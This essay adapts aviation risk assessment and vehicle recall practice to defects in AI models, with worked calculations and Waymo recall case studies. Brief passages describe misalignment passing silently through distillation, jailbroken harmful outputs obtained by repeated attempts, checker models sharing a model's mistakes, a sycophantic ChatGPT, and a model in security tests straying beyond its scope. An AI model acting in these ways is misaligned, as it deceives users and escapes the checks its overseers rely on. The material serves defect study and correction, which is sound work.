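But an AI developer often cannot list the products that use its model. An aircraft manufacturer's service bulletin usually gives the number of airplanes that need the work. When anyone can download a model's weights, nobody keeps a record of every product built on it. The developer may know the number of downloads but not which products use the model. It could borrow the FAA's multiplier and estimate what share of products are affected, but that would not help it warn anyone.

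### Traits that pass from one model to another

Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", can pass on traits that nobody would notice in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterward. Misalignment could also spread this way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

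The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. An investigator therefore needs to know which model produced the training data and which base model the student started from, because reading the data would not reveal the problem.

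Models can also inherit a weakness from a shared base without distillation, as the research on pre-existing personas suggested.

### Different developers, same mistakes

Models from separate developers also tend to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

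Two models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a defect. They may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, or the question may be misleading. Two developers should treat their failures as one defect only if one correction would stop both, such as removing a bad dataset that both had used. Otherwise, a failure in one developer's model is a good reason for the other to run the same test, but not to group the two models in one fleet.

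### The TARAM formula

TARAM estimates the harm that one condition will cause across a fleet over a given period:

fleet risk = frequency × exposure × conditional probability × severity

*Frequency* is how often the condition occurs, usually per flight hour. *Exposure* is the number of hours the affected fleet will fly, which is the number of airplanes times the hours each flies per day times the number of days. *Conditional probability* is the chance that the condition leads to a particular accident. If the accident takes several steps, engineers multiply the probability of each step, given the ones before it.

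*Severity* starts from the fatal injury ratio, which the FAA calculates by dividing deaths in past accidents of the same type, including deaths on the ground, by the number of people aboard. The FAA includes accidents that killed nobody, since leaving them out would make that type of accident look deadlier than it is. Multiplying the ratio by the number of people an airplane carries gives expected deaths.

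For airplanes that carry fewer than 150 people, the FAA skips this last multiplication and counts "weighted events" instead. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and an accident that kills half of them counts as 0.5, regardless of the airplane's size.

| Measure | Guideline in the draft |
|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life, 150 people or more aboard | 3 |
| Weighted events over the fleet's remaining life, fewer than 150 aboard | 0.02 |
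| Risk of death for one person | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| Risk to one person while the correction is under way, urgent action considered | 1 in 1 million per flight hour |
| Risk to one person above which passenger service should stop | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

The two fleet guidelines match at 150 people, because 3 divided by 150 is 0.02. The FAA applies the same values to the period while airlines make a correction, but lowers them to one death or 0.0067 weighted events if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident. None of these values is binding, and a risk above two-thirds of a guideline goes to the review board, which can also consider other factors.

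This formula is for parts that fail at random, regardless of age. For parts that wear out, engineers predict how many airplanes will develop the fault and multiply that number by the chance that nobody finds it in time. In the handbook's example of cracked wings on 53 freighters, engineers expect 3.2 airplanes to develop dangerous cracks and estimate that people will miss 1 crack in 20. If every missed crack destroys an airplane and kills everyone aboard, the risk is 3.2 × 0.05, or 0.16 weighted events, which is eight times the guideline.

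### From one report to a result

The handbook's other worked example is about an invented airliner, the ACME 10P. The manufacturer reports smoke and sparks from a passenger entertainment control box above the cabin ceiling. A capacitor had short-circuited because of the box's design, and the heat burned through a container meant to stop fire from spreading. An FAA engineer searches the records and finds eight earlier short circuits in the same kind of box, none of which had burned through the container.

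| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of short circuits | 9 in 8.64 million flight hours | Fleet records |
| Future exposure | 335 airplanes × 2.1 hours a day × 12,053 days, or about 8.5 million hours | Manufacturer's forecast and FAA data |
| Short circuit burns through the container | 1 in 9 | The nine cases |
| Burn-through causes an uncontrolled fire | 1 in 20 | Judgment |
| Fire causes a crash | 9 in 10 | Judgment |
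| Fatal injury ratio | 0.68 | Past crashes |

The engineer should expect about 8.8 more short circuits over the fleet's remaining 33 years. The three conditional probabilities multiply to 0.005, so the fleet risk is 8.8 × 0.005 × 0.68, or 0.03 weighted events. Because the airplane carries only 78 people, the guideline is 0.02, which the fleet risk exceeds. The risk to one person is about 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, far below its guideline. The FAA concludes that the problem seems to warrant an airworthiness directive, issued through the ordinary process with a period for public comment.

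The draft's worksheet mistakenly puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, which would raise the result to 0.15. It also allows 400 days before the fleet reaches the guideline, but the stated inputs give more than 4,700 days.

Finding the eight earlier cases did not change the estimate. They made the failure frequency nine times higher but reduced the chance that a failure causes a burn-through from 1 in 1 to 1 in 9, so the two effects cancel. The result depends on a single burn-through in 8.64 million hours. With only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times as high, which puts the fleet risk anywhere from 0.0008 to 0.17 even if the other inputs are correct. The earlier cases are still valuable because they show that the capacitors fail repeatedly, so a better capacitor would prevent more than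 a one-off failure.

### When every airplane has the fault

The formula needs a frequency, but a design error present in every airplane from its first flight doesn't occur at a rate. In such cases, FAA engineers use the frequency of another important condition in the chain that leads to the accident. They then include the probability of every remaining step, counting each step only once.

The software error in the 737 displays was always present, so an engineer could use the rate at which crews selected one of the seven runways. The conditional probability would then be the chance that blank screens during an approach lead to a crash.

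A defect in a model's weights is always present, so an estimate of its risk has to use how often the trigger occurs. A developer can't make that estimate without first describing the trigger well enough to count its occurrences.

### The 737 MAX estimate

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a flight control system called MCAS put it into a dive, apparently because of faulty sensor data. On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recover, and on December 3 it completed a TARAM analysis, FlightGlobal reported. The analysis covered 4,800 airplanes over the life of the program and assumed that 1 percent of crews would fail to carry out the recovery.

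The FAA's analysis predicted 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths if nobody corrected the system, according to The Columbian. That is nearly a thousand times the draft handbook's guideline of three deaths. The FAA let the airplane keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346, and the FAA grounded the airplane three days later. The FAA's administrator later said the agency had done the analysis to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

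The estimate could make a short delay look tolerable because it spread 15.4 crashes over 35 years, or about one every 27 months. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was about 11 percent. The chance implied by the estimate must have been even lower for those days, because Boeing had not yet built most of the 4,800 airplanes. The crash is a good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, though one crash does not prove it.

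The assumption about crews is an obvious possible source of error. If the analysis had assumed that 10 percent of crews would fail to recover, instead of 1 percent, it would have predicted ten times as many crashes. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". He described choosing a similar number for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would respond wrongly to a failure, got very different answers, and settled on 1 in 100.

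### What the National Academies criticized

After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the review committee, so the committee's criticisms concern the method in general.

Several of them apply directly to AI. The committee found no documented way to estimate the probability of software errors, especially ones that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. TARAM also had no way to assess how reliably pilots, cabin crew and mechanics perform the tasks that airplane safety depends on.

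The committee also worried about failures that are not independent. Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both only if they are independent. One failure often makes another more likely, so multiplying understates the risk. The FAA did consider failures with a common cause, but only through yes-or-no expert judgments, without calculating their probability.

Finally, the handbook then in use did not deal with uncertainty. Analysts sometimes changed one input at a time to see how the risk estimate changed, but they decided when and how to do this themselves. The committee preferred to vary all the inputs together, drawing many random values from each input's plausible range to produce a range of risk estimates. The National Academies also found no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should account for uncertainty.

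The draft handbook answers this in part by recommending that engineers repeat the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain or the risk is above two-thirds of a guideline. But the FAA advises them to vary only one or two inputs and not to set every input to its worst value at once, so they could still miss a dangerous combination. The draft has no section on software errors, and borrowing a method from another field would be difficult. The committee looked at methods from nuclear power and spaceflight and found that some need very many tests, which may not represent the conditions in which people use the software.

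### The same calculation for an AI defect

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model handles 200 million conversations a day and its developer needs 30 days to prepare a correction for a defect. The developer wants to know how much harm the defect will do in that time.

| TARAM term | AI equivalent | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Conversations in 30 days | 200 million a day | 6 billion conversations |
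| Frequency | Conversations that contain the trigger | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 triggers |
| Conditional probability | Triggers that lead to a harmful output | 5% | 3,000 harmful outputs |
| Severity | Harmful outputs that hurt somebody | 1% | 30 harms |

The developer should expect about one harm a day, or one in every 200 million conversations. It can estimate how often the trigger occurs by searching a random sample of its logs, and how often the trigger produces a harmful output by replaying conversations that contain it. The share of harmful outputs that lead to harm is much harder to estimate because, like the chance that nobody finds a crack in a wing, it depends on what people do after the failure. A pharmacist may catch the wrong dose, or the user may not believe it. If the true share is 0.1 percent, the estimated total falls to 3 harms; at 5 percent, it rises to 150.

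The FAA can calculate severity from decades of accident records, but an AI developer has no comparable record for most kinds of harm. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the FAA's guideline values, so a developer that expects 30 harms still has to decide how many would be too many. That limit should presumably be lower for deaths than for lost files.

When a fault, such as an emergency exit that will not open, makes an accident worse without causing it, the FAA counts only the additional deaths. An AI developer should likewise count only the additional harm if its model gives bad advice to people who are already seriously ill, although it is usually harder to know what would have happened to them without the advice.

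The average can also hide a group at much greater risk. Suppose 10 million of the 200 million daily conversations take place in a health app, and half of all triggers occur there. Over 30 days, the app would have 30,000 triggers and 15 of the 30 harms. Its risk would be one harm per 20 million conversations, ten times the overall rate. Following the FAA's rule for sub-fleets, the developer should report that figure separately and might correct the app first.

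The developer could meanwhile reduce the risk by having another model check each answer. If the checker catches 90 percent of harmful outputs, the estimate falls from 30 harms to 3. But the developer must measure the catch rate on outputs from this particular defect. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes and misses half of these outputs, the estimate falls only to 15. This is the committee's point about dependent failures, and the research on correlated errors suggests it may apply even when the checker comes from another company.

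### What a million clean tests show

Suppose instead that the developer has run a million test conversations without seeing a harmful output. The failure rate could still be above zero. For a condition that has never occurred, the FAA suggests estimating the rate by dividing 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, by the exposure so far (here, a million conversations). At that rate, there would have been a 50 percent chance of seeing no failures.

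For a million tests with no harmful outputs, the estimate is 0.693 per million, or about one harmful output in 1.4 million conversations. At 200 million conversations a day, that is about 139 harmful outputs daily. The FAA uses 0.693 because it wants a best estimate and tells engineers not to inflate the risk on purpose. A developer that wants a cautious upper limit can use 3 instead, which gives the highest rate consistent with the clean record at 95 percent confidence, or 600 harmful outputs a day.

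The invented defect's trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations and produces a harmful output 5 percent of the time, or once in 2 million conversations overall. A million tests drawn at random from ordinary use would have a 61 percent chance of missing the defect, even though it hurts someone every day. The developer would need about 6 million random tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, but a tester who already knew the trigger would need only 59.

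The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations. Testers who ask a million questions they wrote themselves, or a million versions of the same few hundred, learn little about how the model responds to a confused user at the end of a long conversation.

### Where the estimate breaks down

Airliners fly roughly the same number of hours each month, and FAA engineers can allow for any large change they expect, but use of an AI model can change overnight. Suppose ten days into the month, a popular video leads people to ask the model about a particular medicine, and the trigger becomes ten times as common. The first ten days produce 20,000 triggers and the remaining twenty produce 400,000. If the other inputs stay the same, the developer should expect 210 harms instead of 30, even though the model hasn't changed. Developers therefore need to update their estimates often from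 recent logs, and an estimate for the next week is much more reliable than one for the next year.

Some users will also look for the failure on purpose. A prompt that makes a model give dangerous instructions can spread in hours, whereas publishing a description of a capacitor fault doesn't make capacitors short-circuit more often. These users also try again when the model refuses. If each attempt works 5 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If 10,000 people a day did this, about 6,400 would get the harmful output, compared with 100 outputs a day in the original calculation. The share that leads to harm would change too, since some of these people are only curious and others intend to use what they get. The developer should calculate the risk from deliberate use separately, though it may have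 little basis for the numbers.

Reports are a poor substitute for any of these inputs, because nobody knows what share of harms people report. If the developer receives three reports in a month, that could mean 30 harms if people report one in ten, or 300 if they report one in a hundred. Even airlines with a legal duty to report differed more than sixfold in how often they reported.

The FAA checks its estimates by applying them to the past and comparing the prediction with what happened. If the invented defect had already been in service for 60 days, the developer would estimate about 60 harms over that period. If only three had been reported, either the estimate would be about twenty times too high or people would be reporting only one harm in twenty, and the developer couldn't tell which from the comparison.

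Where privacy rules allow, the developer could instead contact a random sample of the people who received harmful outputs. If it reached 300 of them and three had been harmed, the estimate would be 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. For the 3,000 outputs in the example, that is about 6 to 87 harms. The range is wide, but it doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

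## Correcting a defect and checking that its occurrences stop

Once the FAA decides that a defect is too risky to leave uncorrected, it usually orders a correction through an airworthiness directive (AD), and its engineers then have to check that the correction works. The closest existing practice for learned systems is the recall of self-driving software in the United States. One company, Waymo, has had to correct some kinds of failure more than once.

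### What a directive orders

An AD gives the unsafe condition, the products it affects, the action that owners must take, and the deadline. The 2015 directive on the Boeing 787's generators, for instance, required owners to switch off the airplane's electrical power every 120 days. An owner who has not complied with a directive breaks the law each time the airplane flies. Owners can make the airplane safe in another way if the FAA approves their proposal.

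The manufacturer normally designs the correction, and the FAA can accept it, reject it or develop an alternative. If the manufacturer will not design one or has gone out of business, the FAA must design it. Its engineers compare the options by how much they reduce the risk, what they cost, how soon airlines can carry them out and how complicated they are. The ideal correction is cheap, easy, quick, completely effective and free of unintended consequences, but the FAA acknowledges that "No situation meets these ideals."

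### Interim and final action

The most effective correction often takes the longest, so the FAA can order a quicker one to reduce the risk in the meantime. For the 787's generators, the repeated shutdowns were the interim action, and Boeing's new software was the final, or "terminating", action.

Engineers estimate the risk for the whole set of corrective actions, such as repeated inspections followed by a new part. They count exposure from when the review board finds an unsafe condition, so it includes the time needed to write the directive. If they don't know how fast airlines will comply, they add half the compliance period to the time needed to issue the directive. With 60 days to issue it and 90 days to comply, they would count 60 + 45, or 105 days of exposure. If the resulting risk is too high, they can shorten the deadline or add an interim measure. They should not lengthen a deadline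 just because the risk would still be under the guideline.

A temporary measure can easily become permanent if nobody is responsible for the final one. The FAA therefore requires the engineer to keep tracking the final action until the agency issues it. The review board must also consider the final action if it has not already done so.

The FAA may need a new directive to add the final action or to cover airplanes that the first directive missed. The new directive has its own number, names the one it replaces, and restates any old requirements that still apply. Owners then have a single current directive, and anyone can trace how the FAA's understanding of the problem changed. EASA replaced its emergency directive on the A320 in this way.

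After the directive comes out, the engineer must use data from service to check that the risk has fallen, and must record any new risk that the correction introduced. For high-profile directives, the FAA recommends having its inspectors collect data on how well the correction works. A record of compliance is not enough, because airlines can all install a new part on time and still have the same failures.

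### Recalls of self-driving software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls in the United States. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report describing the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. An AD contains much the same elements, but in a recall the manufacturer writes the description. NHTSA can demand missing information, investigate, and press for a wider recall.

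Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several of these reports about its automated driving system, which relies heavily on machine learning. In three of them, Waymo describes defects involving school buses (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), flooded roads (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) cover two more recalls, which followed on a single day in November 2026.

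| Recall | Defect | Occurrences cited | Vehicles | Correction | Similar occurrences afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Car drives on before a stopped bus has retracted its stop arm or turned off its flashing lights | 12 traffic citations | 3,067 | Software update, finished before the recall | Yes |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | On faster roads, car may slow but not stop for water it may be unable to cross | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy still in development at filing | None in the filing, 16 days after the event |
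| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Car may enter a construction zone and drive through it at speed | 13 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update | Yes |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; final remedy in development | Too early to tell |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Car may respond wrongly to an officer's signals | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update | Too early to tell |

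Waymo owns all these cars and knows what software each one runs, so it can list the whole fleet as affected by a defect and update every car without contacting any owners. Few language model developers could do that.

One occurrence can be enough to prompt a correction, as it was in the flood recall and for the A320. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its service the same day. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy but required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. That requirement serves much the same purpose as the FAA's rule on tracking.

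The recall form has a separate field for the cause, and Waymo left it blank in all three filings. In the school-bus filing, Waymo explained the cause in the defect description instead. In the flood filing, it described only what the car did, so a reader can't tell whether the error was in how the car assessed the water or in how it responded.

### The school-bus defect

According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. The system already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

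Waymo traces the first known event to September 22. In October its engineers identified the behavior while studying a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They wrote an update that gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way, and Waymo installed it on all its cars between November 5 and 17. On November 24 an NHTSA official sent an email, published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

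This is an unusually clear description of a defect in a learned system. It gives the affected software versions, an explanation of how the failure happened, and the change meant to stop it.

NHTSA defined its own group of incidents much more widely. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered any case of a Waymo car passing, for whatever reason, a school bus that was loading or unloading passengers, about to do so or just finishing. The agency then asked for the causes of each incident, the exact software version, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. An investigator would need these facts to divide a wide group by cause and work out a failure rate.

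Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and complained that five came after Waymo's November 5 letter reassuring it about software updates. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because Waymo did not finish the update until November 17. That can't explain violations after that date. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency has not concluded that the remedy failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that it will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

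Waymo maintains that the update worked. In December 2025 it said performance had "meaningfully improved" (Shepardson, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*, 2025). It responded to the new query by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also claims to be safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). When the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours until the problem was fixed, the company "respectfully declined", according to a district police chief quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

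### What a repeat after the update shows

A failure that looks the same after a correction may have several explanations, and investigators need the software version and the cause to choose between them:

| What investigators find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The car still had the old software | The update had not reached it |
| The car had the new software and again drove on to get out of the bus's way | The correction failed |
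| The car had the new software and drove on for another reason | A second defect |
| Some incidents before the update had that other reason too | The original group was too wide |

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one later case in detail. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

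The January case fits the first sentence of Waymo's description of the defect, which covers cars that stop for a school bus and proceed too early. Anyone who grouped incidents by that sentence would conclude that the update had failed. But the car apparently drove on because a worker gave it a wrong answer, and changing how it ranked the bus's progress against staying stopped would not have corrected that. A check by a second worker might have caught the mistake, and with better recognition of bus signals the car might not have needed a worker's answer. The case therefore looks like a second defect, possibly with two root causes.

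One case provides little information about the others. The NTSB is also investigating an event on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, and NHTSA has kept its total confidential.

Even the finding that most incidents came after the update doesn't establish whether their rate rose or fell. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it covers about 50 weeks after that. If the rate had not changed, about 85 percent of the incidents would have come after the update, so a share of 60 percent would mean the rate had fallen by nearly three-quarters. But the count might stop in January 2026, when Waymo's answers were due, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In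 that case the two periods are about equally long, and the same 60 percent would mean the rate had risen by about half. The number of encounters with stopped buses would show which is closer to the truth.

Waymo's record since March has a similar weakness. It covers the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and it counts citations, which depend on somebody noticing a violation and issuing a ticket. The first known Waymo event did not lead to a citation. The safety researcher Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the behavior was new or had gone unnoticed until people reported it publicly. In its filing, Waymo dates the defect it describes to the August release, which would make that defect new, but the filing does not establish whether cars may have passed buses earlier for other reasons.

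Two or three more violations also followed a joint test, according to an official cited in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The official had provided seven school buses from different manufacturers for the four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A test of how well cars recognize buses would not necessarily reveal a mistake by a remote worker.

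When a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation instead of putting every incident involving schoolchildren in one group.

### Three rounds of freeway corrections

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated its software in June.

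The recall described the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. The update addressed both problems and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. If one change would have stopped some of the failures and a different change the rest, the recall covered two defects. Combining the corrections probably made the cars safer sooner, but it also made a later failure harder to interpret, because any part of the update could have been inadequate.

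Rivers reports that eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three others on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide and filed the November recall, attributing the problem to unusual circumstances, Claims Journal reports. The new recall covers closed lanes in general and includes cars with the sixth-generation driving system, which the June recall left out.

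The California regulator thus treated the incidents as one continuing problem, while Waymo filed a new recall with a wider description. Neither account establishes whether the June update failed or the later incidents had another cause. Waymo cited 13 events in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These counts don't help much in deciding which explanation is right, because Waymo's fleet had grown and it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Comparing the rates would require the number of freeway miles or, better, the number of closures the cars encountered.

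Engineers need to know which explanation is right before they can repair the software. But the regulator could act without knowing, because under every explanation Waymo's June tests had covered too few of the closures its cars would meet.

### What a model developer can change

The developer of a language model has much the same choices as Waymo, though they differ in speed, reach and side effects:

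| Correction | Typical speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Hours | Products that use the new prompt | May affect unrelated answers |
| Filter | Hours or days | Outputs that the filter recognizes | Blocks some good answers and leaves the fault in place |
| Rollback | About a day | Every deployment the developer can switch back | Removes improvements and may restore old faults |
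| Retraining | Weeks or months | Deployments that adopt the new version | May change unrelated behavior |
| Withdrawal | Almost immediate on the developer's own servers | Everything there, but not copies that others have downloaded | Users lose the service |

OpenAI combined two of these when ChatGPT became sycophantic, changing the instructions first and then rolling the model back. A new correction usually takes longer. Waymo took 18 days from deciding on its school-bus update to installing it on the last car, and it kept receiving citations for the behavior until three days before the installation was complete. A developer facing a similar delay should look for an interim measure, such as switching off one tool or declining one kind of request. Such a partial withdrawal, like Waymo's suspension of freeway rides, can work before anyone understands the defect if the trigger is broad and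 easy to recognize.

Changing a model's instructions is quick, but the fix can be fragile. In Anthropic's replays of its security-test incidents, a reminder of which systems were in scope was much less effective after Claude Mythos 5 had taken a few more turns, so a test that ended right after the reminder would have greatly overstated its effect. New instructions can also harm answers they were not meant to change, as Anthropic found when a line asking for shorter replies made Claude Code worse.

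Retraining can generalize far beyond the examples used for it. In one case, training on correct health advice nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in a model. But the treated models in *Conditional misalignment* still misbehaved when the input resembled the original bad data. On this evidence, a developer can expect a good correction to cover many rewordings, but should test most heavily on inputs that resemble the data that caused the fault.

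Corrections can also cause new failures, because every correction changes the system. The release that caused the school-bus defect is an example, though Waymo doesn't describe it as a correction. The features for staying out of a bus's way had caused no such trouble before, but they became dangerous when Waymo changed the separate part of the system that predicts other road users' behavior. Testing the predictions alone might have shown an improvement. Such interactions are even harder to foresee in a language model.

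### When to close a record

Before a developer treats a defect as corrected, it should do five things:

1. Replay every case in the group on the corrected system, as many times as on the old one.
2. Test new cases of the same kind that nobody used to design the correction.
3. Compare unrelated behavior before and after the correction.
4. Watch the rate of failures in use, relative to how often the trigger occurs.
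5. Decide before the release what will reopen the record.

Engineers at the invented online pharmacy have deleted the length limit that caused 11 of the chat assistant's dangerous answers in a month, and those conversations now rarely fail in replays. That completes the first step, which covers only questions that customers have already asked.

For the second step, pharmacists who have not seen the correction could write 300 new questions about other medicines. Some should use different wording, come at the end of a long conversation, or press for a short answer, since a customer who writes "quick answer please" may trigger the failure again. If the model fails on none of the 300, its failure rate for questions like these is probably below 1 percent (3 divided by 300, at 95 percent confidence).

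The third step needs more tests, because side effects may be small. Suppose the assistant handles 90 percent of ordinary requests well. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 87 percent, the engineers would need to test about 1,800 requests on each version. They should also consider what this particular correction could harm. Without a length limit, the answers will be longer, and customers may stop reading before they reach the warning.

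In the fourth step, the engineers compare the number of dangerous answers after the correction with the number expected if it had done nothing. At 11 a month, the chance of seeing none in eight days would be only about 5 percent, so about a week without one is good evidence that the correction helped. Showing that it removed at least 90 percent of the failures would take nearly three months without one. Both figures assume that customers ask about medicines as often as before and report problems as readily. If they don't, the engineers should count medicine questions instead of days and check a random sample of the answers themselves.

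The fifth step matters because people find it easy to explain away a repeat once they have announced a correction. Waymo's school-bus filing gave no number of later incidents that would count against the update, so the company and the regulator have to argue about what those incidents mean. The pharmacy could decide to reopen the record if it receives four or more similar complaints in a month. It would receive that many in fewer than 3 percent of months if the correction had removed 90 percent of the failures, but almost certainly would in any given month if the correction had done nothing.

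A single complaint should also reopen the record if replays show that the original cause produced it in the corrected system. The record should also be reopened if a new model version, prompt or tool makes one of the old cases fail again, so the developer has to keep those cases and rerun them before each release. A complaint that looks the same but has another cause, like the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin, should get its own record with a link to the old one.
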